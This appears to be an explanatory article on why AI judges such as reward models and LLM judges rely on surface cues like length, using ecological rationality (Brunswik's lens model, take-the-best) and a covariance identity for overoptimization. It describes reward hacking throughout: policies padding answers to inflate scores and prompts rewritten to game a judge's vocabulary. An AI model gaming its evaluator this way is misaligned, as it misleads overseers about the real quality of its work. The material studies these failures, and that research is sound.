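# When surface cues are valid guides for AI evaluators, and how optimization breaks them

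## AI evaluators, surface cues and optimization

Developers of language models need to tell better responses from worse ones, but many tasks, such as writing a summary or giving advice, have no answer key, so a judge has to evaluate the responses. The judge may be a human rater, a reward model (a neural network trained to predict which of two responses people would choose) or a general-purpose language model asked for a verdict. Checking content is slow and often hard, while length, layout and tone are easy to notice, and all three kinds of judge lean on these surface cues. How much harm this does depends heavily on where the responses came from.

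Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a reward model on WebGPT, a dataset of about 19,600 comparisons between long answers to questions. The model's scores agreed with the human choice in 61.5% of test pairs. Random guessing would agree in 50%, and always picking the longer answer matches the human choice in 55.7% of the dataset. Among eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and number of tokens (words or pieces of words) averaged 0.72. The model was thus a mediocre but usable ranker of answers that had not been written to raise its score. They then trained a language model to raise that score. Its answers grew from an average of 100 tokens to 230, and nearly all of the gain in score came from the added length.

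The pattern persists in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B against a recent open reward model, and Qwen's answers on a chat benchmark doubled in length, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A longer answer may be better, but after this kind of training the score alone no longer shows whether it is.

### How a judge yields a score

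A human rater usually receives a prompt and two responses and picks one. Single picks are noisy, so developers take a majority vote over several raters or pool many picks into a win rate. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) built a language model for the internal applications of the Russian company T-Tech and used a majority vote of three annotators. Human labels cost too much to collect at every step of training, which is the main reason developers use the other two kinds of judge.

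A reward model is typically a language model with an added output that gives a single number, $\hat R(x,y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into the probability that a rater picks the first response:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{\exp \hat R(x,y_1)}{\exp \hat R(x,y_1)+\exp \hat R(x,y_2)}$$

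Training adjusts the network's weights to make the choices people made in the preference pairs as probable as possible under this formula. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the zero point is arbitrary. A gap of one point means a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. Training uses any feature that predicts the choice, whatever reason people had for choosing. If raters picked longer answers somewhat more often because those answers were more complete, length itself will serve as a predictor. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons equally well, and that collecting more comparisons does not settle which one is right.

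*FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines two modes in which language models act as judges. A pointwise judge takes one response and returns a score or label, while a pairwise judge takes two and returns a preference. Swapping the order of the two answers can flip a pairwise verdict, and the two modes can contradict each other about the same answers. The usual remedy for the order problem, which Tsymboi and colleagues also used, is to run every comparison in both orders and average the results. The way the question is posed also matters. With one uniform pairwise prompt, Tsymboi and colleagues' judge reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 with expert annotators (0 is chance agreement, 1 is complete agreement). Using reference answers for tasks that have them, and checklists for the rest, raised kappa to 0.85, but the two figures partly measure different things because matching a reference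 is a different task from stating a preference.

A pointwise judge can also give a more fine-grained score than its verdict. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, gave judges a school mathematics problem and a proposed solution, without the correct answer, and asked whether the solution's final answer was right. A fitted curve converted the difference between the judge's logits (raw scores for possible next tokens) for "Yes" and "No" into a value between 0 and 1, which served directly as a training reward.

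### Cues, quality and the two scores

A surface cue is a property of a response that a judge can identify without checking the content, such as length, bulleted lists or confident wording. Quality is what the judge is meant to assess, such as correctness or usefulness to the person who asked. The distinction depends on the task, since length is part of quality when someone asks for one sentence, but it is usually clear. A heuristic judge is one whose scores depend largely on surface cues. The term is not a criticism, because these cues can be informative, as when length slightly predicted which WebGPT answer people preferred. A cue's validity is how often it picks out the preferred answer, and it can differ considerably between sets of responses.

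Once somebody uses a score to change what a model produces, it helps to distinguish the proxy score, which is being optimized, from the gold score, a trusted measure of quality used only to check the optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) could not afford enough gold labels from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy models on those labels. As they optimized against a proxy, both scores rose at first, but then the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising, a stage called overoptimization.

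This setup avoids measurement error by defining the gold model's scores as the truth. In other settings, a gold score is a measurement with its own errors. Li and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-4B against their reward model, then tested it on two benchmarks judged by language models. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 66.6 to 85.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto but fell from 40.1 to 33.9 on AlpacaEval. A team that had checked only Arena-Hard-Auto would have reported a large success. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, recommends that studies state what their independent evaluations measure.

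Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 article on monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is a sound warning but too strong as a prediction. Wahi gives a trivial counterexample in which a proxy exceeds the true score by the same constant for every response. The proxy is always wrong, but it ranks the responses perfectly, so selecting on it does no damage. Whether optimization does damage depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimization can reach.

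### Policies and the distance between them

A policy is a language model regarded as a probability distribution: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, is the same model before optimization. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the first has moved from the second:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

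The divergence is calculated by drawing responses from the new policy, working out how many times likelier each one is than under the reference policy, and averaging the logarithms of those ratios. Two identical policies have a divergence of zero. If the new policy produces only the top 1% of the reference policy's responses, in their old proportions, the divergence is the logarithm of 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

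Training against a judge often includes a charge for this distance. The KL-regularized objective is to find the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,\hat R(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $\beta$ sets the price per nat. The exact solution multiplies the reference probability of every response by $\exp(\hat R(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales. With $\beta = 0.04$, the standard value in the experiments of Singhal and colleagues, a lead of only 0.1 points would make a response about twelve times likelier relative to its rival than before. Practical training does not reach that optimum, but the calculation shows how small a systematic preference needs to be. The penalty limits how far the policy travels. It has no bearing on the direction, and some experiments, Wang's among them, leave it out.

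### Four uses of a score

Comparing fixed outputs exerts the least optimization pressure because the judge's scores don't change the responses. Leaderboards compare outputs this way, as does the benchmark that the T-Tech team built from its own traffic. If a team then deploys the highest-scoring of five models, it introduces some selection, but a choice among five leaves little room to exploit the judge's mistakes.

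Best-of-n selection samples $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The weights stay as they were, and every response it returns is one the model could have written anyway. The usual formula for its divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is strictly an upper bound. It grows slowly: 16 samples give 1.8 nats, and the 60,000 samples that Gao and colleagues went up to give about 10. Selection of this kind can do plain good. In an experiment that *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports, language-model judges picked from the responses of an unchanging policy, and a separate, larger model graded the picks. The mean gain over a single response rose from 7.8 points with 4 samples to 17.2 with 40. The grader comes from the same model family as one of the two judges, so they may share some blind spots, but it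 would take a lot of shared error to explain a gain of that size.

Prompt optimization rewrites a model's standing instructions to raise its score. An optimizer, often another language model, proposes edits, a judge scores the resulting responses, and the winning prompt is used for every later input. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes one such loop, in which an edit raised the judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit got the model to use the judge's preferred vocabulary, but according to Wahi, the model's precision in identifying defects did not change. The record of earlier edits gave no sign that the judge was sensitive to keywords. *PrefPO* (2026) uses the term "prompt hacking" for prompts that game the evaluation criteria in this way.

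Even without gaming, the winning prompt's score tends to be too high, an effect known as the winner's curse. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), the optimizer chose its best candidate on 24 tasks, using a judge whose verdicts vary from run to run. When several scores are noisy, the highest one is partly due to luck.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The policy writes responses, the judge scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. This repeats with the updated policy, often for hundreds of steps, so behaviour too rare to appear in a best-of-n sample of any practical size can become common. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used algorithm, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the update scales each one's influence by how many standard deviations its score is above or below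 the group's mean. If all the responses in a group are equally correct, their scores differ only by what the judge adds for length or style. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives these small differences as much influence as large differences in correctness would have in another group.

The order of the four is a rule of thumb. Wahi warns against any universal ranking, because a small change can concentrate probability on an exploit that was already close to the model's normal behaviour, and a one-line instruction can change responses more than a long one. KL divergence does not settle the ranking either, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more of it than best-of-n does for a similar amount of optimization.

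### Ordinary outputs are ordinary only for a given judge

Ordinary outputs are responses that nobody has selected or trained against the judge in question, though other judges are now more likely to have shaped them already. The starting policies of Gao and colleagues had learned only from demonstrations that people wrote, so their outputs had barely been shaped by any judge. Li and colleagues started from Qwen3 chat models that had already gone through post-training, which for such models normally includes learning from preferences. A model can also pick up cues from another model's responses. Tsymboi and colleagues fine-tuned their model partly on responses from a larger one, and its answers on a Russian chat benchmark lengthened from 961 tokens to 1,332 before their own reward model was used. Some of that increase probably reflects habits learned from the larger model.

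A new judge may therefore score responses already shaped by optimization against an older judge with similar preferences. Even if no one has optimized against the new judge, a cue that both judges reward may already be a weaker sign of quality. Lamparth and colleagues advise developers who try to remove a bias from a reward model to test the result on at least two reference policies. The same advice seems right for any claim that a cue can be trusted.

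Every heuristic judge raises two questions. The first is when a cue tracks quality well enough, across the ordinary outputs the judge will score, to justify relying on it. The second is how that changes once people start selecting or training responses for the score.

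## Ecological rationality: when a simple cue is a good guide

A rule of thumb is ecologically rational if it suits the environment where it is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of insect-eating birds. Where most insects sit on plants, a bird that picks them off the leaves eats better than one that hunts in the air, but elsewhere the reverse may be true. Whether a judge can rely on length or layout also depends on the environment, and psychologists have found ways to measure how reliable such cues are.

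### Brunswik's lens model

In the 1940s and 1950s, the psychologist Egon Brunswik started from the fact that people and animals rarely perceive the thing they need to know about, so they infer it from cues. In his lens model, a hidden property produces several observable cues, and the judge combines them into a single judgement, roughly as a lens focuses light that has spread from a point.

Suppose a reader wants to know whether an answer about tax law is correct but cannot check it. Correctness is the hidden property. Correct answers may cite a statute more often than wrong ones, run longer because they cover the exceptions, or sound more certain. These cues are imperfect and overlap, since an answer that covers the exceptions will probably cite more statutes. The reader weighs each cue to form an overall impression.

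A cue's ecological validity is its correlation with the hidden property, such as correctness, across the answers being judged. Its utilization is its correlation with the reader's judgements of those answers. The two can differ because validity depends on the answers, while utilization depends on how the reader judges them. The reader may trust a confident tone that is as common in wrong answers as in right ones, or overlook a citation that would have shown whether an answer was correct.

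Kenneth Hammond and colleagues turned the model into algebra in 1964, and Ledyard Tucker gave the lens model equation its usual form in the same year:

$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$, called achievement, is the correlation between the judgements and the hidden property.
- $R_e$ is the predictability of the environment: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the hidden property.
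- $R_s$ is the judge's consistency: how closely a weighted sum of the same cues reproduces the judgements.
- $G$ is the correlation between those two weighted sums. It equals 1 when the judge weights the cues in the proportions that the environment warrants.
- $C$ is the correlation between the parts of the property and of the judgements that the weighted sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something relevant that is not on the list of cues, for example by redoing a calculation.

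With hypothetical values of $R_e = 0.6$, $R_s = 0.9$, $G = 0.8$ and $C = 0$, achievement is 0.43. Perfect weights ($G = 1$) would raise it to 0.54. Achievement would also reach 0.54 if the weights stayed the same and the evaluator read the content well enough to raise $C$ to 0.3.

A purely heuristic judge has $C$ near zero and $R_s$ near one, which reduces the equation to roughly $r_a = G R_e$. Its accuracy therefore cannot exceed $R_e$, however its weights are adjusted. Because $R_e$ and $G$ both depend on the responses, the same judge can be accurate on one set and inaccurate on another without any change in its weights.

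The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes two limits of the model as an account of how people think. People faced with more than about three cues tend to stop weighing them all and use a simpler method, and the model makes the strong assumption that the environment itself is linear. Later researchers kept Brunswik's separation of judge and environment but dropped the weighted sum.

### Cue validity and the discrimination rate

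The psychologists Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, studied paired comparisons, which makes their definitions easy to carry over to pairwise judges. Their task was to say which of two German cities has more inhabitants. The cues were yes-or-no facts, such as whether a city has a soccer team in the top league. A cue's validity $v$ is the share of right inferences among all the inferences it allows:

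$$v=\frac{R}{R+W}$$

Here $R$ counts the pairs in which the city with the positive cue value is larger, and $W$ counts those in which it is smaller. Neither count includes pairs in which both cities have a team or neither does. Among the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the city with the team was larger in 87% of the remaining pairs.

How often a cue separates two objects at all is its discrimination rate. If a share $x$ of $N$ objects has the positive value and a share $y$ the negative one, the rate is

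$$d=\frac{2xy}{1-1/N}$$

Gigerenzer and Goldstein give both figures for their nine cues:

| Cue | Validity | Discrimination rate |
|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Former exposition site | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Soccer team in the top league | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| State capital | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| University | 0.71 | 0.51 |
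| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | 0.30 |
| Formerly in East Germany | 0.51 | 0.27 |

A cue's usefulness depends on how often it applies as well as on its validity. The national capital cue is always right when it applies, but it decides only 82 of the 3,403 possible pairs, so someone who used it alone and guessed on the rest would be right about 51% of the time. The university cue is much less valid than the soccer cue but applies to far more pairs, and either one alone, with guessing on the rest, gives about 61%.

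Cues in AI responses involve the same trade-off. An answer that contradicts itself is very likely the worse of two, but most pairs contain no such answer. Length separates almost every pair, because two answers rarely have the same number of tokens. The formula also shows that a yes-or-no cue separates the most pairs when half the objects have it. Once every response to a prompt is a bulleted list, the presence of a list cannot help a judge choose between them, however valid that cue was before.

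Both figures depend on the reference class, the set of objects used to calculate them. In the published data, seven of the ten largest cities have a team and three do not, which gives 21 pairs in which only one city has a team. The soccer cue points to the larger city in 10 of those pairs, or 48%, which is no better than chance, compared with 87% across all 83 cities. A judge's accuracy could easily fall in a similar way if its developers validated it on responses of mixed quality and then used it to rank responses from several strong models.

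### Take-the-best on the city task

Take-the-best, the rule that Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed, bases each decision on one cue. A person who has heard of only one of the two cities picks that one. A person who has heard of both goes through the cues in order of validity, stops at the first one on which the cities differ, and picks the city with the positive value. If the cities don't differ on any cue, the person guesses.

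The first four cues do not distinguish Hamburg from Cologne. Neither city is the national capital, and both have been exposition sites, have a top-league team and are on the Intercity line. Hamburg is a state capital and Cologne is not, so the search stops there and the answer is Hamburg, which is correct (1.65 million people against 0.95 million). The next cue, the one-letter licence plate, favours Cologne, but the rule does not use it. Counting positive cues would have produced a tie at five each.

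The rule also makes clear mistakes. Essen and Stuttgart tie on the first two cues, so the rule picks Stuttgart based on the soccer cue, although Essen has about 47,000 more inhabitants. Essen is in the industrial belt, but that can't change the choice because lower-ranked cues never override a higher-ranked one.

To measure how much accuracy is lost by ignoring so much information, Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people who recognized from none to all of the cities and knew from 0% to 100% of the facts about them. Each simulated person answered all 3,403 questions, once with take-the-best and once with each of five rules that add up all the cues. One of the five was multiple regression, the standard statistical method for finding the best weights, which computed its weights using the true populations. Averaged over most of these states of knowledge, take-the-best answered 65.8% of questions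 correctly and regression 65.7%. When people knew all the facts about the cities they recognized, regression was slightly ahead, at 69.4% against 69.1%. Take-the-best looked up 5.9 cue values per question on average, while the other rules used all 20.

This was a test of hindsight, because regression had computed its weights from the same cities that were in the quiz. A fairer test computes the weights, and the order of the cues, on some cities and asks about others. *Reproducing Results* (Whitmore, 2021) did this with 200 random splits of the data into halves. On the half used for fitting, regression scored 75.2% and take-the-best 74.9%. On the other half, regression fell to 70.8% and take-the-best to 71.0%. *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009), a retrospective review, describes the city result as a win for take-the-best, but a gap of 0.2 points is a tie. The review's average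 over 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics is better evidence for the rule. Regression fitted the known data best there, but take-the-best and a plain count of positive cues both predicted new cases more accurately. Take-the-best needed 2.4 cues per decision, while the other two needed 7.7.

Regression is a weak benchmark by current standards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and colleagues later found that standard machine-learning methods did as well as take-the-best on such tasks. Critics also point out that the rule starts with its cue order already set, although someone has to estimate and sort the validities first. The experiments therefore don't establish that one cue is generally better than many, but they do show that a rule can ignore most of the available information and lose little or no accuracy. Following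 a simple cue is therefore not enough reason by itself to condemn a judge.

A mishap in the original tournament shows how much the choice of test pairs can matter. A variant called take-the-last, which first tries whichever cue settled the previous question, beat every competitor by some 10 percentage points in early runs. It won because the program presented the pairs in a fixed order, starting with the largest city against all the others, so a cue that had just worked tended to work again. With the pairs shuffled, it averaged 64.5%, below take-the-best. Brunswik had argued for this reason that experiments should sample situations as they occur in the judge's normal surroundings, a principle he called representative design.

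### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton claim that heuristics can have a less-is-more effect, in which additional information or computation beyond a certain point lowers accuracy, even if it takes no effort. This is a stronger claim than the usual defence of heuristics, which is that they save effort but lose some accuracy.

The explanation is statistical. Suppose someone fits a prediction rule to a sample, and imagine repeating this with many different samples. The average squared error on new cases then has three parts:

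$$\text{expected error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}+\text{noise}$$

Bias is the distance between the rule's average prediction and the truth. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one sample to the next. Noise is the variation that no rule could predict. A rule that always answers "7" has no variance, but its bias is large unless the truth happens to be near 7. A very flexible rule can match every case in its sample, including the accidents, and will give quite different predictions when fitted to a different sample.

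Leaving out a cue can produce less error than estimating its weight. In a toy example, the correct weight of a minor cue is 0.2, and the available data give an estimate with a standard error of 0.5. Ignoring the cue sets its weight to zero, which gives a squared error of $0.2^2 = 0.04$. Estimating the weight gives a squared error of $0.5^2 = 0.25$ on average. Estimation is better only when the standard error drops below 0.2, which takes more than six times as much data.

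The case for tolerating bias is even stronger for a pairwise judge. The decomposition above applies to squared error, but a choice between two responses is either right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that bias and variance are not additive when all errors count equally. If a judge overrates every long answer by a fixed amount but still usually ranks the better answer first, the bias causes few wrong choices, though it causes many when the answers are close in quality and differ in length.

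Four conditions favour simple rules. The first is a dominant cue. If the correct weights of four yes-or-no cues are 8, 4, 2 and 1, each weight exceeds the sum of those below it, so take-the-best and the full weighted sum always agree. The second is redundancy, because a cue that nearly always agrees with the first adds little. The third is a small sample, which makes estimated weights unreliable, as in the toy example. The fourth is a criterion that is hard to predict, because noise then outweighs the small gains that fine-tuning the weights could bring. For the rule that just counts positive cues, Gigerenzer and Brighton cite rough thresholds from 1975 work by Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth: the cues explain at most half the variance in the criterion, there are at most ten objects per cue, and the cues correlate with each other.

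These conditions help but are not necessary. On the city task, a weighted sum of the cues explained 87% of the variance and the average absolute correlation between cues was only 0.19, yet take-the-best performed about as well as regression.

The recognition step produces a different less-is-more effect. In a pilot study with 26 students in Chicago, the German cities they recognized were larger than those they didn't in about 80% of comparisons. Suppose someone recognizes half of the 83 cities and knows nothing else about them. In about half of all pairs, they recognize exactly one city, and choosing it is right 80% of the time. They guess on the rest, so they score about 65% overall. Someone who recognizes all 83 cities but knows nothing else about them has to guess on every pair and scores 50%.

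It is less clear how much of this applies to AI judges. A person using take-the-best has only a handful of facts, while a reward model has billions of weights and is not trained to stop after one good cue. But human preferences are noisy, and subtle factual errors are rare in the data and hard to learn from, whereas length is present in every comparison. A learned judge can therefore come to rely on length for much the same statistical reason that a small sample favours a simple rule. That would make the reliance understandable, but whether it is also sound depends on the responses being judged.

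### Accuracy and consistency

A judgement can only be called biased relative to a standard, and psychologists have used two. Coherence requires judgements to be consistent with one another and with the rules of logic and probability, while correspondence requires them to match the facts.

From the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky built the heuristics-and-biases programme largely on violations of coherence. In one of their problems, 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness who identifies colours correctly 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was blue. Most people put the probability that it was blue at 80%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

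$$\frac{0.15\times 0.8}{0.15\times 0.8+0.85\times 0.2}=\frac{0.12}{0.29}\approx 41\%$$

Gigerenzer's side answers that consistency is a poor measure of success. A variant of take-the-best that tries the cues in random order can be intransitive, ranking city A above B, B above C and C above A. It was still right in 64.7% of cases, about one percentage point below the best rules in the tournament. Gigerenzer and others have also argued that some demonstrated fallacies are partly caused by how the question is worded. In a well-known case, people read a description of a politically engaged woman named Linda and judge it more probable that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an experiment by Klaus Fiedler in which the share of people who made this error dropped from 77% to 27% when the question asked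 about frequencies instead of probabilities.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that the dispute was merely about terminology. They had a point, since both camps accept that heuristics depart from the full calculation and that this sometimes leads people into error. A rule that does well on average can still fail on a recognizable class of cases, and the heuristics-and-biases tradition's experiments, which are designed to provoke errors, are a good way to find that class. Gigerenzer's side also needs some coherence, because take-the-best requires a consistent ranking of cues before it can start.

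Tests of coherence and correspondence detect different faults in AI judges. Coherence can be tested without an answer key, because if swapping the order of two answers flips a judge's verdict, at least one of the verdicts is wrong. But a judge that always picks the longer answer passes every such test, since its verdicts are transitive and do not depend on order. Those verdicts may still be no better than chance. Only a comparison with a trusted measure of quality can show this, so correspondence has to be the main standard for deciding whether a surface cue is a good guide.

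### When a preference for length is an error

By this standard, a judge's preference for longer answers is an error only if the judge gives length more weight than its validity warrants in the outputs being judged. Validity and weight are different kinds of number, so comparing them takes some care.

When a judge has no information except a weak cue, its best policy is to rely on that cue every time. In the WebGPT comparisons described earlier, a judge that could see only length would be right in 55.7% of cases if it always picked the longer answer. If it instead picked the longer answer in a random 55.7% of pairs, to match the cue's validity, it would look more moderate but be right in only 50.6%.

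Most judges do have other information, so the weight they give a cue should depend on how much it adds to that information. Suppose a judge can verify the facts in both answers. If longer answers are better mainly because they contain more correct facts, length now adds little. Its weight should shrink towards zero, or below zero if the extra words are padding, even though the validity of length on its own hasn't changed.

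There is a rough way to check a score for overweighting. If a score is the best possible prediction of quality from the information that the judge has, including the cue itself, then

$$\rho(\text{cue},\text{score})=\frac{\rho(\text{cue},\text{quality})}{\rho(\text{score},\text{quality})}$$

where $\rho$ is a correlation. A less accurate judge should thus look more dependent on the cue, because it has less else to go on. If the quantities are normally distributed, being right in 55.7% of pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, and the 61.5% that Singhal and colleagues' reward model achieved corresponds to about 0.35. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.5. The observed correlation between the model's scores and length was 0.72.

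This suggests that the model overweighted length, but by much less than comparing 0.72 directly with 0.18 would imply. The estimate is crude because the correlation of 0.72 comes from a different set of answers than the two percentages, and because the calculation treats human preference as quality. If the raters themselves overvalued length, the model overweighted it by more than this estimate.

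The same reasoning explains why giving a judge a different kind of information can help more than correcting its weights. When the T-Tech team gave its judge reference answers, it supplied a cue with far higher validity than any surface property, at least for tasks with a definite answer. Take-the-best would check this cue first and use length only to decide the pairs that tie on it. But if a model answers nearly every question correctly, most pairs tie on correctness, and length still decides most of the verdicts.

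### The fixed environment

All of these results assume that using a cue does not change the environment it comes from. This assumption is easy to overlook in the city task, because German cities do not acquire soccer teams in response to people using soccer teams to guess their population. Testing on held-out cities relaxes the assumption only a little, since the new cities come from the same country and nobody chose them to mislead the rule.

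Recognition is often a good guide to quality or importance, but it can fail when advertisers exploit customers' reliance on it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein give the example of the clothing company Benetton, whose campaigns aimed only to make people recognize the brand and gave no information about the product. Customers kept using the same rule, but the company had changed what recognition was evidence of. Training a model on a judge's scores likewise changes the responses the judge will score next, so a cue's validity measured on the old responses may not hold for the new ones.

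## How optimization changes the correlation it relies on

For an idealized kind of optimization, a short formula gives the exact point at which rewarding a cue starts to lower quality.

### The covariance identity

Take a single prompt. Let $q(y)$ be the quality of a response $y$ and $c(y)$ its cue score, for instance its length, and suppose for now that the judge looks at nothing but the cue. The optimized policy is the reference policy with every response reweighted by an exponential factor:

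$$\pi_\eta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta c(y)}}{Z(\eta)},\qquad Z(\eta)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\eta c(y)}$$

The number $\eta$ is the optimization pressure. At $\eta=0$ the distribution of responses is unchanged, and as $\eta$ grows, probability moves towards responses with a high cue score. $Z(\eta)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see how fast a response gains or loses probability, take the logarithm of $\pi_\eta(y)$ and differentiate. The derivative of $\log Z(\eta)$ is the mean cue score under the current policy, $\mathbb{E}_\eta[c]$, so

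$$\frac{d\pi_\eta(y)}{d\eta}=\pi_\eta(y)\,\big(c(y)-\mathbb{E}_\eta[c]\big)$$

A response becomes more common if its cue score is above the current average and less common if it is below. Multiplying by $q(y)$ and summing over all responses gives the rate of change of mean quality:

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[q]=\mathbb{E}_\eta[q\,c]-\mathbb{E}_\eta[q]\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[c]=\operatorname{Cov}_\eta(q,c)$$

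Correlation is covariance divided by the two standard deviations, so the two always have the same sign. Optimizing for a cue that correlates positively with quality in ordinary outputs therefore improves quality at first. But the covariance on the right side of the equation is calculated under the current policy, which changes during optimization. Once that covariance turns negative, further optimization lowers quality.

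Replacing $q$ with $c$ shows that the mean cue score rises at a rate equal to the score's variance, which is never negative. The mean score rises whether or not quality does, so a rising training score is not evidence that quality is improving. Dividing the rate for quality by the rate for the score gives $\operatorname{Cov}_\eta(q,c)/\operatorname{Var}_\eta(c)$, the slope of the regression of quality on the cue among current responses. This slope is the quality gained per point of score.

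With many prompts, the mean over prompts changes at a rate equal to the average of the covariances within each prompt, so differences between prompts drop out. If easy questions get both longer and better answers, length and quality will correlate across a pooled dataset, but a policy can't exploit that correlation because it has no control over which questions it gets. To find out whether a cue will stay valid under optimization, a developer has to compare responses to the same prompt.

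Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, published a version of the identity for soft best-of-n. This variant of best-of-n selection draws $n$ responses and, instead of always taking the one with the highest proxy score, picks one at random with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is the response's percentile by proxy score. The derivative of mean true reward with respect to $\lambda$ is the covariance of true reward and $u$. Khalaf and colleagues call the value of $\lambda$ at which this covariance reaches zero the hacking threshold.

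### A worked example

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answer to a question. Thin answers are short and fairly good, informative ones are longer and better, and padded ones are very long and useless. Their quality is 2, 4 and 0, and their cue score, length in hundreds of words, is 1, 2 and 4. The reference policy writes thin answers 60.0% of the time, informative ones 39.9% and padded ones 0.1%. Reweighting by $e^{\eta c}$ gives the following:

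| Pressure $\eta$ | Thin | Informative | Padded | Mean quality | Correlation of length and quality | Validity of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 39.9% | 0.1% | 2.80 | 0.97 | 99.6% |
| 1 | 35.2% | 63.6% | 1.2% | 3.25 | 0.66 | 95.1% |
| 1.5 | 24.2% | 72.2% | 3.6% | 3.37 | 0.14 | 83.3% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 74.6% | 10.2% | 3.29 | −0.48 | 55.3% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 47.9% | 48.5% | 1.99 | −0.94 | 6.4% |
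| 4 | 0.3% | 11.8% | 87.9% | 0.48 | −0.99 | 0.4% |

Length is at first a nearly perfect guide to quality, and mild optimization replaces thin answers with informative ones, as a developer would want. Mean quality peaks at about 3.38 near $\eta=1.6$. At that point, informative and padded answers are gaining probability equally fast at the expense of thin ones, so the 2-point gain from replacing thin answers with informative ones cancels the 2-point loss from replacing them with padded ones. Beyond that point, padded answers gain probability faster than informative ones, and mean quality falls.

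At the peak, the longer answer is still the better one in 79% of pairs that differ in length. It may seem odd that a cue can be right most of the time while optimization on it has stopped helping. The reason is that validity counts pairs, while covariance also weighs them. For two independent draws $y$ and $y'$ from the policy,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(q,c)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q(y)-q(y'))\,(c(y)-c(y'))\big]$$

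so each pair counts by its gap in quality times its gap in length. A pair of a thin and an informative answer contributes $2\times1=2$. A pair of an informative and a padded answer contributes $-4\times2=-8$, and one wrong pair of this kind cancels four right ones. A pairwise accuracy figure for a judge, however high, therefore cannot show on its own that the score is safe to optimize.

An audit of ordinary outputs could easily miss the problem. A random sample of 500 answers from the reference policy has a 61% chance of containing no padded answers. The auditor would then see only thin answers and informative ones, and among those, length tracks quality perfectly.

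The whole failure comes from overrating one rare kind of answer. If the judge had instead scored some rare excellent answer too low, the policy would only have missed an opportunity. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) use this asymmetry to repair rewards in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They train a policy on the flawed proxy reward, ask people to compare its behaviour with a reference policy's, and learn a correction that mainly lowers the reward for behaviour the proxy overrated. In their benchmarks, this took far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The method also finds errors that optimization leads to, which a sample of ordinary behaviour may miss.

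Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for a broad class of selection methods including best-of-n and exponential reweighting, mean true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. If so, a developer who found a peak could stop looking for a higher one. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too general. It fails if the example includes a fourth answer with a cue score of 8, a quality of 10 and a probability of one in a trillion. Mean quality then rises to 3.37 as before, falls to 0.55 at $\eta=4$, and climbs to 9.64 at $\eta=6$. The claim does hold if average quality, as a function of the score, rises and then falls at most once. That assumption is plausible for length, but someone would have to check it.

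### From pressure to training settings

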